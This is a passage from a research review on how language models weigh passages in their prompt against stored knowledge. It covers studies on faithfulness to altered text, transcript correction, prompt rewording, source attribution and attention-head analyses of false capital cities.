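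But when one version of the prompt told the models to use what they knew about Mandarin and ignore any new rule, they still used the new meaning 59.7% of the time. The high rates of using the new definition therefore don't show that these models are good at following instructions about which source to use. Turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.5 ignore the rule when told to, but pushed two Qwen models towards using the new meaning almost every time.

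This test differs from the contest's Redefine task in two obvious ways. Its definition supplies the exact English word the model should write, whereas redefining π requires a further step. Most of the contest's models also had no training as assistants. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Other recent work also finds that models can follow false or altered input. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" as the ending to "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true, fictional and false versions of 912 sets of facts. False facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 with the judge model that the researchers trusted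 more, but the drop was 0.177 with a second judge. When the researchers grouped the facts by whether the writing model took them to be true, only small models' scores clearly declined from true to fictional to false.

### Passages that contradict school science

Model size looks less helpful in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a test that uses full passages. The researchers took multiple-choice science questions for schools, picked a wrong option for each at random, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. The passage also included distracting paragraphs on the same general topic, and it was not supposed to mention any of the other options.

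One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetised wood, so the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic", not "Wood is buoyant". The test has 1,000 such questions. The 18 chat models received a prompt to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. These passages were fluent and had no leftover clues from a name swap, so coherence is not enough to make a model follow a text. In the earlier tests with simple facts, ChatGPT had followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time. The results may differ because a principle of school science is much better established in the training text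 than the name of a film's director. The passages were also harder to use, because the researchers asked for passages that didn't make the answer immediately obvious.

Not every failed item means the model overrode the passage with what it knew, because a model that chooses a third option also fails. The exact answer phrase appeared in only 68.9% of the passages, but the large drop remained when Ming and colleagues looked only at those passages.

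*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the scores of all 18 models, which makes it possible to compare sizes within a family:

| Family | Smaller model (weights) | Followed the passage | Larger model (weights) | Followed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 75.7% | 14 billion | 60.8% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 73.8% | 12 billion | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68.5% | 70 billion | 55.2% |
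| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 66.5% | 70 billion | 60.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 55.7% | 27 billion | 55.7% |
| Command R | 35 billion | 69.3% | 104 billion | 73.6% |

The larger model did worse in four families, the same in one and better in one. Size also predicts little across families. Command R+, with 104 billion weights, scored about the same as Mistral, with 7 billion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9% and GPT-4 Turbo 41.2%. How each company trained its models probably matters at least as much as size. The scores also include questions that a model couldn't answer without the passage, so part of the difference may come from how many questions each model could answer without it.

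In another part of FaithEval, the passage lacked the answer and the right response was "unknown". Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models did better on this part, by 10.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1. In the part where the passage contradicted science, the larger models in these same families were less faithful to the text than the smaller ones.

The low scores were not a fixed limit on what small models could read. *Copy-Paste* also trained Llama-3-8B to prefer answers that reuse the passage's wording, and its score rose from 66.5% to 92.8%. (The training set included some FaithEval questions, which the researchers left out of the test.)

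### Correcting transcripts that were already right

Many people use language models to clean up automatic speech transcripts, where most of the words are already right. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this introduces errors, using recordings of synthetic Russian speech, Russian audiobooks and English medical dictation. The main model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can process audio as well as text.

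The model corrected drafts that it had made itself from the audio and transcripts from a separate speech recogniser. It corrected each kind once with only the text and once with the recording as well. The break rate is the share of error-free transcripts that contained at least one error after correction.

| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's output, text only | Recogniser's output, with audio |
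|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical transcript, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it had only the text, but left the phrase alone when it also had the audio. The text-only prompt had told it to fix only likely mistakes and to leave a fragment unchanged if unsure. On the synthetic recordings, text-only correction also reduced the share of technical terms transcribed correctly, from 69.0% to 66.1%. This suggests that many of the errors it introduced were in rare words, which a model is more likely to mistake for errors.

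This is a less clear-cut failure than in the copying task, because the prompt did invite changes, and knowledge of the subject sometimes produced good ones. Without the audio, the model correctly changed "forxa" to the drug name "forxiga". With the audio, it missed that repair. The usual measure, the overall share of wrong words, combines repairs and damage. On medical dictation it improved slightly after text-only correction of the drafts, by 0.88 percentage points, although the model had broken about one in eight of the transcripts that were already right. (The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.)

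The text-only and audio versions used different prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the recording. Kudryavtsev and colleagues argue that this difference makes the result on damage more convincing, because the text-only prompts were stricter about leaving text unchanged. The break rates for audiobooks and medical dictation are based on few error-free transcripts and include changes that affect only spelling conventions, such as joining "post operative" into one word.

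The study found large differences between models, though it didn't compare sizes within a family. Without audio, the open model Voxtral rarely edited its own drafts and reduced the errors in only 1.5% to 3.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 24.2% to 27.8% for Gemini. OpenAI's GPT Audio made many changes even with the recording. When it corrected the recogniser's output, it introduced errors into 21.3% of the correct transcripts in one collection and 31.4% in another.

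## Rewording the question: the 2023 prompting experiments

The wording of the prompt affected the results of several of these tests. GPT-4 handled contradictory sentences badly under one prompt and well under another, and a single solved example got PaLM to copy misspelled words. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. They kept the model, the passage and the question the same and changed only the phrasing around them, to see how much they could reduce the model's tendency to override the passage with what it knew, without retraining it.

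Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat. The passages came from Natural Questions, with names swapped by Longpre and colleagues' method. They kept only the questions that a model could answer correctly without a passage, so that the model had a stored answer to every question in the test. This left 2,773 questions for GPT-3.5.

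### Five versions of one request

One example in the paper is a passage that calls Elon Musk the chief executive of Twitter. GPT-3.5's knowledge dated from before the last quarter of 2021, and when asked who held the job, it answered "Jack Dorsey". The five versions of the request would look like this:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | [passage] Q: Who is the CEO of Twitter? |
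| Attributed | [passage] Q: Who is the CEO of Twitter based on the given text? |
| Instruction | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. [passage] Q: Who is the CEO of Twitter? |
| Opinion | Bob said, "[passage]" Q: Who is the CEO of Twitter in Bob's opinion? |
| Combined | The same instruction, followed by the opinion version |

The researchers didn't write the instruction themselves. A language model proposed candidates after seeing a few altered passages with the desired answers, and a program picked the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. The winner is quite mild, since it tells the model to read the passage but doesn't forbid it to use anything else. (Later experiments test stricter instructions.)

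Zhou and colleagues based the opinion version on how people answer questions. People can often answer a factual question from memory, because it usually has one right answer, but to say what Bob thinks they have to check what he said, because opinions differ. A model's training data probably includes many texts that name Twitter's chief executive, but none that report this Bob's view of who it is.

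Another possible reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that asking for Bob's opinion removes the conflict between the text and the facts. A plain question about a false passage forces the model to choose between them. If the question is about Bob's opinion, the model can answer "Elon Musk" without accepting that it is true, because Bob can be wrong. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether either describes what happens inside a model.

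### Results on altered passages

Without any worked examples in the prompt, every rewording reduced override:

| Version | GPT-3.5: passage's answer | GPT-3.5: original answer | GPT-3.5: memorisation ratio | Llama 2: memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| Attributed | 71.9% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Instruction | 74.2% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| Opinion | 79.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 16.4% |
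| Combined | 79.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Just adding "based on the given text" cut GPT-3.5's ratio by more than half. The opinion version cut it further, and the combined version had the lowest ratio for both models. In the Super Bowl example, GPT-3.5 answered "Bosco" only when the prompt used the opinion version, whether or not it also included the instruction.

The combined version's lead over the opinion version is less impressive than the ratios suggest. GPT-3.5 gave the passage's answer about equally often under both. The ratio was lower under the combined version only because the model gave the original answer less often and gave other answers instead. At least 13% of the outputs under the combined version contained neither name, compared with at least 9% under the plain version.

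The gains were smaller on relation extraction, where the model reads a sentence and picks from a list the relationship between two named people or things. GPT-3.5's ratio fell from 22.5% to 15.9% with the combined version, but the attributed version raised it slightly, to 24.6%. The instruction lowered the ratio more than the opinion wording did. Llama 2 mostly failed at this task, with a ratio of 81.6% for the plain version and 72.8% for the combined one.

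### Examples with false facts

The paper's introduction reports that GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio fell from 35.2% to 3.0%. The 3.0% came from combining rewording with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt, not from rewording alone. Each example had an altered passage, a question and the false answer that the passage supported. A search program chose examples that resembled the question being asked. Zhou and colleagues also tried examples with unaltered passages and true answers.

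| Examples in the prompt | Plain version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| True facts | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| False facts | 7.0% | 3.0% |

With the plain question, false-fact examples reduced the ratio to 7.0%, slightly lower than the best rewording achieved without examples. The examples left little for the rewording to improve.

True-fact examples made override much worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can answer questions about well-known facts without reading the passage, so these examples don't show that the passage matters. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models. Training on swapped passages almost removed override, while training on passages that lacked the answer encouraged it. The true-fact examples also taught GPT-3.5 to give short answers. The share of outputs containing only the passage's answer rose from 6.2%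 to 35.1%, even though the model overrode the passage more often.

Llama 2's results were a little different. True-fact examples slightly lowered its ratio with the plain version, from 44.6% to 41.1%, but raised it with the combined version, from 15.1% to 27.5%. False-fact examples lowered the ratio to 8.4% with the plain version and 5.2% with the combined version. On relation extraction, false-fact examples cut the ratio with the plain version from 81.6% to 16.2%, far more than any rewording had.

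False-fact examples are harder to use outside a test. The researchers had many passages altered in the same way as the test passages, so each example showed the model exactly the kind of change it would have to handle. Someone who wants a report summarised doesn't know which claims the model will replace, and would have to invent suitable examples. The result does show that GPT-3.5 could read the altered passages well enough to answer most of the questions, so misreading didn't cause most of its failures with the plain prompt.

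### Passages with no conflict and passages with no answer

A prompt that makes a model follow false passages could also worsen its answers when the passages are ordinary. To check, Zhou and colleagues ran the same questions with the original passages. GPT-3.5's output contained the correct answer 92.1% of the time with the plain version, 91.3% with the opinion version and 90.5% with the combined one. Adding false-fact examples did not lower these rates, which were 93.6% with the plain version and 92.7% with the combined one.

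This check covers only cases where the model already knew the answer and the passage agreed with it. The model could have answered correctly from either source, so a prompt that shifted its reliance from one to the other would barely change the score. The check leaves out questions that the model would get wrong without the passage, which are the main reason for using retrieval. It also doesn't measure the errors that result when the passage is wrong and the user wants the truth. Every switch to the passage's answer is then a factual error, and the combined version produced many more switches than the plain one.

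The other test concerned passages that don't answer the question. It used 113 questions about recent news, 50 of which had no answer in the retrieved documents. One question was from which African country the runner Mo Farah had been trafficked to the UK, and the retrieved text was a commentary by a gas campaigner. With the plain version, GPT-3.5 answered "Somalia", although "I don't know" was among the choices.

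GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" for 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the plain version, 65.3% with the attributed version, 81.6% with the instruction, 83.3% with the opinion version and 87.8% with the combined one. It got every answerable question right with all five, so it wasn't just declining more often. Llama 2 improved only from 14.3% to 36.7% on the unanswerable questions. Adding three solved examples to the combined version raised its score on those questions to 91.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 43.5%. With so few questions, one answer changes a score by about two percentage points.

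The opinion wording later helped GPT-4o much less. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) asked it questions about Singapore government policy after removing the relevant entry from the material it could consult, so the right response was to decline. When a prompt asked GPT-4o to cite its sources and say when it found nothing relevant, it declined in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on how the researchers supplied the material. It declined in 32% to 39% with the opinion wording, and in 49% to 61% with a strict instruction to rely solely on the supplied material. When GPT-4o did answer, about a quarter to a third of its answers were at least partly correct.

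### Retests on later models

Researchers who develop ways of retraining models or changing how they generate text often use Zhou and colleagues' prompts as a comparison. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, repeated the swapped-name test on Natural Questions with three newer open models. (They also list Llama 2, but its memorisation ratios are identical to those in the 2023 paper.)

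| Model | Plain | Attributed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.4% | 39.3% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 32.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 50.7% | 32.6% | 22.7% |

The three versions rank in the same order as for GPT-3.5, but the newer models overrode the passage more often with each one. The ratio is harder to interpret here because many outputs contained both names. With the plain version, 60.7% of Llama 3's outputs contained the false name and 69.5% the true one, so at least 30% contained both. In some of these, the model may have reported what the passage said and then openly corrected it.

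The results were less consistent on ConFiQA, a test that Bi and colleagues built from encyclopedia-style passages about well-known people and places with one or more facts changed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tried the same prompts on the same test with the same model, Llama-3-8B. These are the shares of answers that followed the passage when only one fact was false:

| Study | Plain | Attributed | Combined |
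|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 35.8% | 25.7% | 32.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 26.2% | 47.3% | 66.2% |

The prompts helped a great deal in one study and made results worse in the other. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Bi and colleagues gave no credit for an answer that also mentioned the true name or denied the false one, so a prompt that led Llama 3 to report the passage and then correct it would have lowered its score. But stricter scoring doesn't explain why their plain version scored higher than the one in *ParamMute*. Bi and colleagues also found that the combined version raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.0% to 58.0%, so its effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

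Huang and colleagues also tested the case that the 2023 accuracy check left out. They collected questions to which Llama-3-8B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer from memory, then supplied a real passage with the right one. Averaged over six question sets, the combined version reduced the share of answers that repeated the old mistake from 10.9% to 7.9%, but it also reduced the share that gave the passage's correct answer from 63.4% to 55.6%. The model lost between two and three correct answers for every old mistake the prompt prevented. The attributed version changed both shares by only about one percentage point.

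A memorisation ratio would not show most of this loss. On one of the collections, HotpotQA, correct answers fell from 60.3% to 47.8% while the ratio improved slightly, from 18.7% to 18.3%. A question about "Bob's opinion" of an encyclopedia article is unusual, and the phrasing may make the passage harder to use. Llama 3 may have answered such questions at greater length or declined them more often.

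*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off between two kinds of error. When passages contradicted what a model knew, a prompting method of this kind reduced the share of answers based on stored knowledge from 16.4% to 9% on questions from SQuAD, but increased the share that used the wrong detail from the passage from 7.1% to 14.1%. The combined error rate hardly changed. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it fell from 18.8% to 15.4%.

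Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy across three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights and four sets of questions. The combined version changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.9 percentage points, with an average gain of 2.6. The attributed version ("based on the given text") did better than the combined one in 8 of the 12 comparisons, so there was little reason to mention Bob in prompts for these models.

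### Two opposite trends with size

Zhou and colleagues also tested the prompts on four OpenAI models, which they list as having 0.3, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights. The memorisation ratio generally fell with size when they counted only facts each model had memorised, meaning that larger models answered from the passage more often, but it rose with size when they counted every question in the set.

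Both trends can hold because the larger models knew far more of the answers. The numbers of known facts were 121, 132, 756 and 2,773, in order of size. A model can only override a passage with an answer that it has stored, so the overall rate is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{override}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{override} \mid \text{knows})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model knows 5% of the facts in a set of documents and overrides the text for 60% of those. It then overrides the text for $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$ of all the facts. A large model that knows 60% of the facts and overrides the text for 30% of those does so for $0.60 \times 0.30 = 18\%$ of all the facts. The large model is half as likely to override the text on a fact it knows, but it produces six times as many overrides in total because it knows many more of the facts.

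The overall trend is fairly clear from the actual counts. With the plain version, the largest model gave the original answer to 32.1% of its 2,773 known questions, or about 890. The smallest model could have done so on at most 121 questions, even if it had ignored every passage.

The fall among known facts is harder to interpret, because each model was tested on different questions. The smallest model's few known facts were probably among the most famous, while the largest model's 2,773 must have included many more obscure ones. If famous facts are harder to override, this would make the small model look more resistant to the passages than it is. A fairer comparison would give all four models the same 121 questions. The larger models may also have been better at finding the false answers in the passages.

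The two-factor account may explain why larger T5 models overrode the text more often in Longpre and colleagues' tests. It doesn't explain the same trend in Xie and colleagues' swapped-name tests, which used only facts that each model knew. On single false facts, Bi and colleagues also found a higher memorisation ratio for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 (34.4%) than for the 7-billion one (29.4%), and the highest for GPT-4o (82.5%). They chose popular subjects so that models would know the facts, but they didn't test each model's knowledge, and their scoring penalised open corrections. Both factors can change with size, and the second doesn't always fall as models grow.

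### Whether it matters who made the claim

The opinion version both credits the passage to Bob and asks what Bob thinks. More recent studies test the effect of crediting a claim to someone. The broadest is *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Harmful Factuality*. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics.

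One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the correct answer is a bank. Some prompts put a wrong claim before the question, either from the user ("The answer is department store, I assume") or from a document ("The answer is department store, documents say"). Other prompts contain a correct claim, or one claim from each source.

Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct claim from a user or a document raised the odds of a right answer. The document's claim had the larger effect in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference for documents was modest, with the user's effect averaging about 0.9 times the document's. This ratio ranged from 0.43, a strong preference for documents, to 1.55, a clear preference for users. Post-training moved models towards documents, lowering the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and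 from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

The wording may explain part of the preference for documents. On the common-sense questions, the user "assumed", "supposed" or "reckoned", while documents "stated" or "indicated", so the user also sounded less certain. But on the mathematics questions, the user's verbs were less tentative ("calculated" or "determined"), and the preference was about as strong.

The difference between the user's claim and the document's almost disappeared when the claim repeated the details of the question, as in a full sentence about revolving doors that ended "according to recent findings" or "from what I recall". The user's claim then had 0.97 times the effect of the document's on common sense and 0.99 times on mathematics. When a prompt contained both claims, models relied more on the one immediately before the question.

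Instructions about which source to use were only partly effective. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, to use only its own knowledge and completely ignore claims from users and documents. By their measure, this raised its knowledge's share of the three sources' combined influence from 45.6% to 60.0%, leaving 40.0% to the claims it was told to ignore.

Stronger labels produce larger differences. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models the same wrong answer to trivia questions, credited either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source made seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4, abandon 45% to 88% of their initially correct answers. It generally had more effect than the user, though the two had about the same effect on OLMo-2 and neither swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open models,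 the same claim had the least effect when credited to a tentative source and the most when credited to a verified one.

Kumar and Chopra also changed the numbers that three of the open models compute while reading the prompt, without changing its text. They shifted the pattern typical of claims attributed to a source towards the one typical of claims attributed to a user. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how readily the models accepted the two kinds of claim. The models seem to represent where a claim comes from, although the patterns may also reflect other differences between the two wordings.

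In one experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 9 of 13 models preferred information credited to an institution over information with no stated source, but crediting it to a named individual had less consistent effects.

These findings make it less likely that GPT-3.5 followed the passage because it was attributed to "Bob". Bob is a private individual with no stated expertise, and the later studies suggest that models give such a person no more weight than a document, and often less. But those studies asked for the right answer, so the reliability of each source was relevant. Bob's reliability is irrelevant to the question Zhou and colleagues asked, which was what Bob thought. The change in the question may therefore have mattered more than the change in attribution. Testing this would require keeping "Bob said" and asking the plain question, which none of the five versions did.

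## False capital cities: what happens inside the model

The experiments described so far compared models' inputs with their outputs. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and see how changing them affects that answer. They usually do this with very short prompts because a full passage contains too much to trace. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?"

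The prompt supports "London" and the model's training supports "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues call the task ambiguous, because nothing in the prompt indicates which answer the model should give. "Warsaw" is therefore not a clear error here, although it would be in a summary. These experiments measure which source has more influence when the model has no instruction to prefer either.

### How the model computes an answer

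A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, its running internal state. Researchers call this the residual stream. The states then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds two things to them:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the state of one token after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_l$ is what its feed-forward part adds.

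Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and brings over information in proportion. At the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear, a head might give most of its weight to "London" and so raise that word's score. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Earlier research linked it to stored facts, with the feed-forward part adding what the model has learned about Poland at the token "Poland". Heads in later layers can then carry that information to the end of the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

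Because the final state is a sum, researchers can convert what a single head added into scores. For example, a hypothetical head that adds 3 to the score of "Warsaw" and 1 to that of "London" favours the stored answer by 2. Researchers can also convert the whole state after each layer to see which answer it favours, a method called the logit lens. Both methods are approximate, because later layers process what earlier ones added. Researchers therefore also change a head's output and check whether the model's answer changes.

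### One head for geography

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, which they ran on GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia is a series of small open models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it. The models gave the stored capital more often when the country's name appeared often, and gave the false capital less often when that capital's name was also common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave more stored answers, starting with the most common countries.

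The inserted name has the opposite effect to the one Longpre and colleagues found, where T5 gave famous replacements more often. One possible reason for the difference is that every false answer here is the capital of another country. A famous capital such as Beijing is strongly linked to China, which may make it a worse fit for Poland.

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that a model had answered with the stored capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. They calculated how far each head favoured one answer over the other, then multiplied the output of the most promising heads by various factors. The best result came from multiplying the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7. This head, which they call a memory head, favoured stored capitals, so the change made it lower the likelihood of "Warsaw"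 instead of raising it.

On the full set of prompts, this change raised the share of outputs naming the false capital from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share naming the stored one from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% for the false capital.) The false capital gained about 60 percentage points while the stored one lost only 39, so about a third of the gain came from outputs that had named neither city. The change also removed the effect of name frequency. Other changes had smaller effects. Strengthening a head that favoured the false capital raised that city's share by about 12 points, and strengthening the memory head raised the stored capital's share only to 50%.

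This is a large effect for one head, but the head does not seem to control the choice between text and memory in general. Yu and colleagues found that many of the words it tended to promote were geographical. They then made the same change on facts from other fields, with prompts such as one that attributes an Apple chip to Google. The model gave both the answer stored in memory and the one stated in the prompt less often, and gave other answers more often.

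Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found two kinds of attention head in the later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: memory heads, which bring in the stored answer, and context heads, which bring in the stated one. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against the stored capital raised the average share of answers that gave it from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the stated capital raised its share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, but those are all geographical too.

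Jin and colleagues also compared this with simply prompting the model to answer from the text. These are the shares of answers that Llama-2-7B took from the false text:

| False text | No change | Prompt | Heads removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, one sentence | 53.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Capital, rewritten as a document | 4.0% | 2.2% | 73.4% | 85.3% |
| Official language | 80.3% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
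| Country | 46.8% | 41.5% | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| Continent | 69.1% | 80.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The prompt worked almost perfectly on the sentence about capitals, but it slightly reduced use of the text in three of the other four tests. Llama 2 almost always ignored the document version, which is an exception to the finding that longer, more fluent text is more persuasive. Removing heads helped in every row, though the researchers did not test how this affected the model's other abilities.

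Yu and colleagues found it harder to make models recall stored answers than to make them copy from the text, as did Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. Farahani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal state of three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Switching a model from copying to recall required a change ten times as strong as the reverse. The switch to recall worked only when they changed the state at the false answer, and it made the output less fluent. But Jin and colleagues got gains of similar size in both directions, so the difference may depend on the method.

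### Heads that change roles

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the heads using one kind of prompt, a bare false sentence followed by a question. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, checked whether the same heads did the same job when the false claim came in a fluent paragraph. They used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and ranked its heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false capital after a single sentence. These are the results for the top four:

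| Head (layer, number) | Change after one sentence | Change after a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads made the model more likely to follow a false sentence but less likely to follow a false paragraph. A head that looks like a memory head on one prompt can therefore help the model use the text on another, even when both prompts have the same country and false capital.

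The effects of the changes also weren't additive. When Gemma read false paragraphs, it gave the true capital a probability of only 0.03. The most effective change raised this to 0.12, and the top three together raised it to 0.24. The top ten together raised it only to 0.14, although each had helped on its own.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which one head both copies from the text and recalls facts. It gives the stored answer if

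$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

where $C_2$ sets how much the head attends to the subject ("Poland") and $C_4$ how strongly it then promotes the learned fact. $C_1$ and $C_3$ do the same for the word it could copy from the text. Suppose copying is winning. Both layers then look like parts of the copying process, so a researcher who wants the stored answer might remove both. But copying depends on the first layer. Once that is gone, the head in the second layer recalls the fact instead, and removing it too destroys the answer the researcher wanted.

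To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues selected heads that helped with both sentences and paragraphs. They ran the model once to record the heads' normal output, then again with scaled copies of that output added. With false paragraphs about six kinds of fact, this raised the share of true answers from 0.2% to 73.4% in Gemma-2B and to 83.0% in Llama-2-7B.

Li and colleagues also used the method in the other direction, to make three models follow the prompt on five tests, including Longpre and colleagues' swapped names and proverbs with unusual endings. Changing the heads raised the average score by 21 to 32 percentage points. A prompt raised it by only 2 to 5 points and made almost no difference on the proverbs. These models were not trained as assistants, so a prompt may work better on models that have learned to follow instructions.

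Two more studies show how much the form of the prompt matters. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 a false statement such as "iPhone was developed by Google", then had it complete the same sentence. It repeated the false answer 96% of the time. They found that the attention heads favouring "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Making two of these heads attend five times as strongly to the false answer raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 46%. When they left the heads unchanged and instead asked a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, the share was 49.8%.

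The change to the heads worked best for products whose names begin with the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. Dotsinski and colleagues also looked for specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much larger model, but changing the most promising ones raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. More heads may be involved in such a model, or the logit lens may have missed the right ones. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) proposes instead that the choice of source depends on a single direction in the running state. Requests for one source or the other corresponded to different values along that direction only in models that were good at following such requests.

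### Early and late layers

*Memory vs. Context?*, a study from September 2026, repeated the capital test on 31 models and used the logit lens to find where in the layers the scores for "Warsaw" and "London" diverge. In every model family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the layers. This fits Jin and colleagues' account, in which early feed-forward layers add information to the names, middle layers carry the question to the end of the prompt, and late attention heads bring in one of the two answers.

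But processing in the early layers can still decide the outcome. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that read both text and images a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer in 2.2% of cases when given the name and 83.0% when given a picture. The gap varied a lot between models and kinds of fact, and in Gemma-3-27B it was small or slightly reversed.

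The researchers then blocked attention from the name to the false statement. The models shifted strongly towards the stored answer, but most of the shift disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward output from a normal run. This suggests that attention to a conflicting statement normally reduces the recall of stored facts at the name. With a picture, the model takes more layers to identify the subject, and by then much of the recall has already happened. Asking the models to write out their reasoning did little to close the gap.

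### Larger models and stored capitals

*Memory vs. Context?* tests 31 models: seven Pythia, four GPT-2, 11 of Alibaba's Qwen3 and nine of Mistral's Ministral-3. They have between 124 million and 32 billion weights. The researchers used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact from Li and colleagues' collection.

They measured the effect of size with a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by size with their order by share of stored answers. It is +1 if the two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

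| Fact | Prompts | Average share of stored answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| All | | 24% | +0.53 |

Larger models gave more stored answers for every kind of fact, but the trend varied between model families. For capitals, the trend was +0.90 among the Qwen3 models trained only to predict text and +0.14 among the post-trained ones.

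The researchers also had each model complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is" without the false statement. Accuracy rose steadily with size, from 13% to 53% in the Pythia series and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights could not name any author in the set.

As in the earlier comparisons of model size, some small models may therefore seem to follow the text only because they have no stored answer. The correlations were highest for facts that small models often couldn't recall, so they partly measure how much each model had learned. Capitals and official languages give better evidence, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights could recall 85% or more of them. For these facts, the correlation was weaker but still positive. The researchers didn't recalculate it using only the facts that each model could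 recall.

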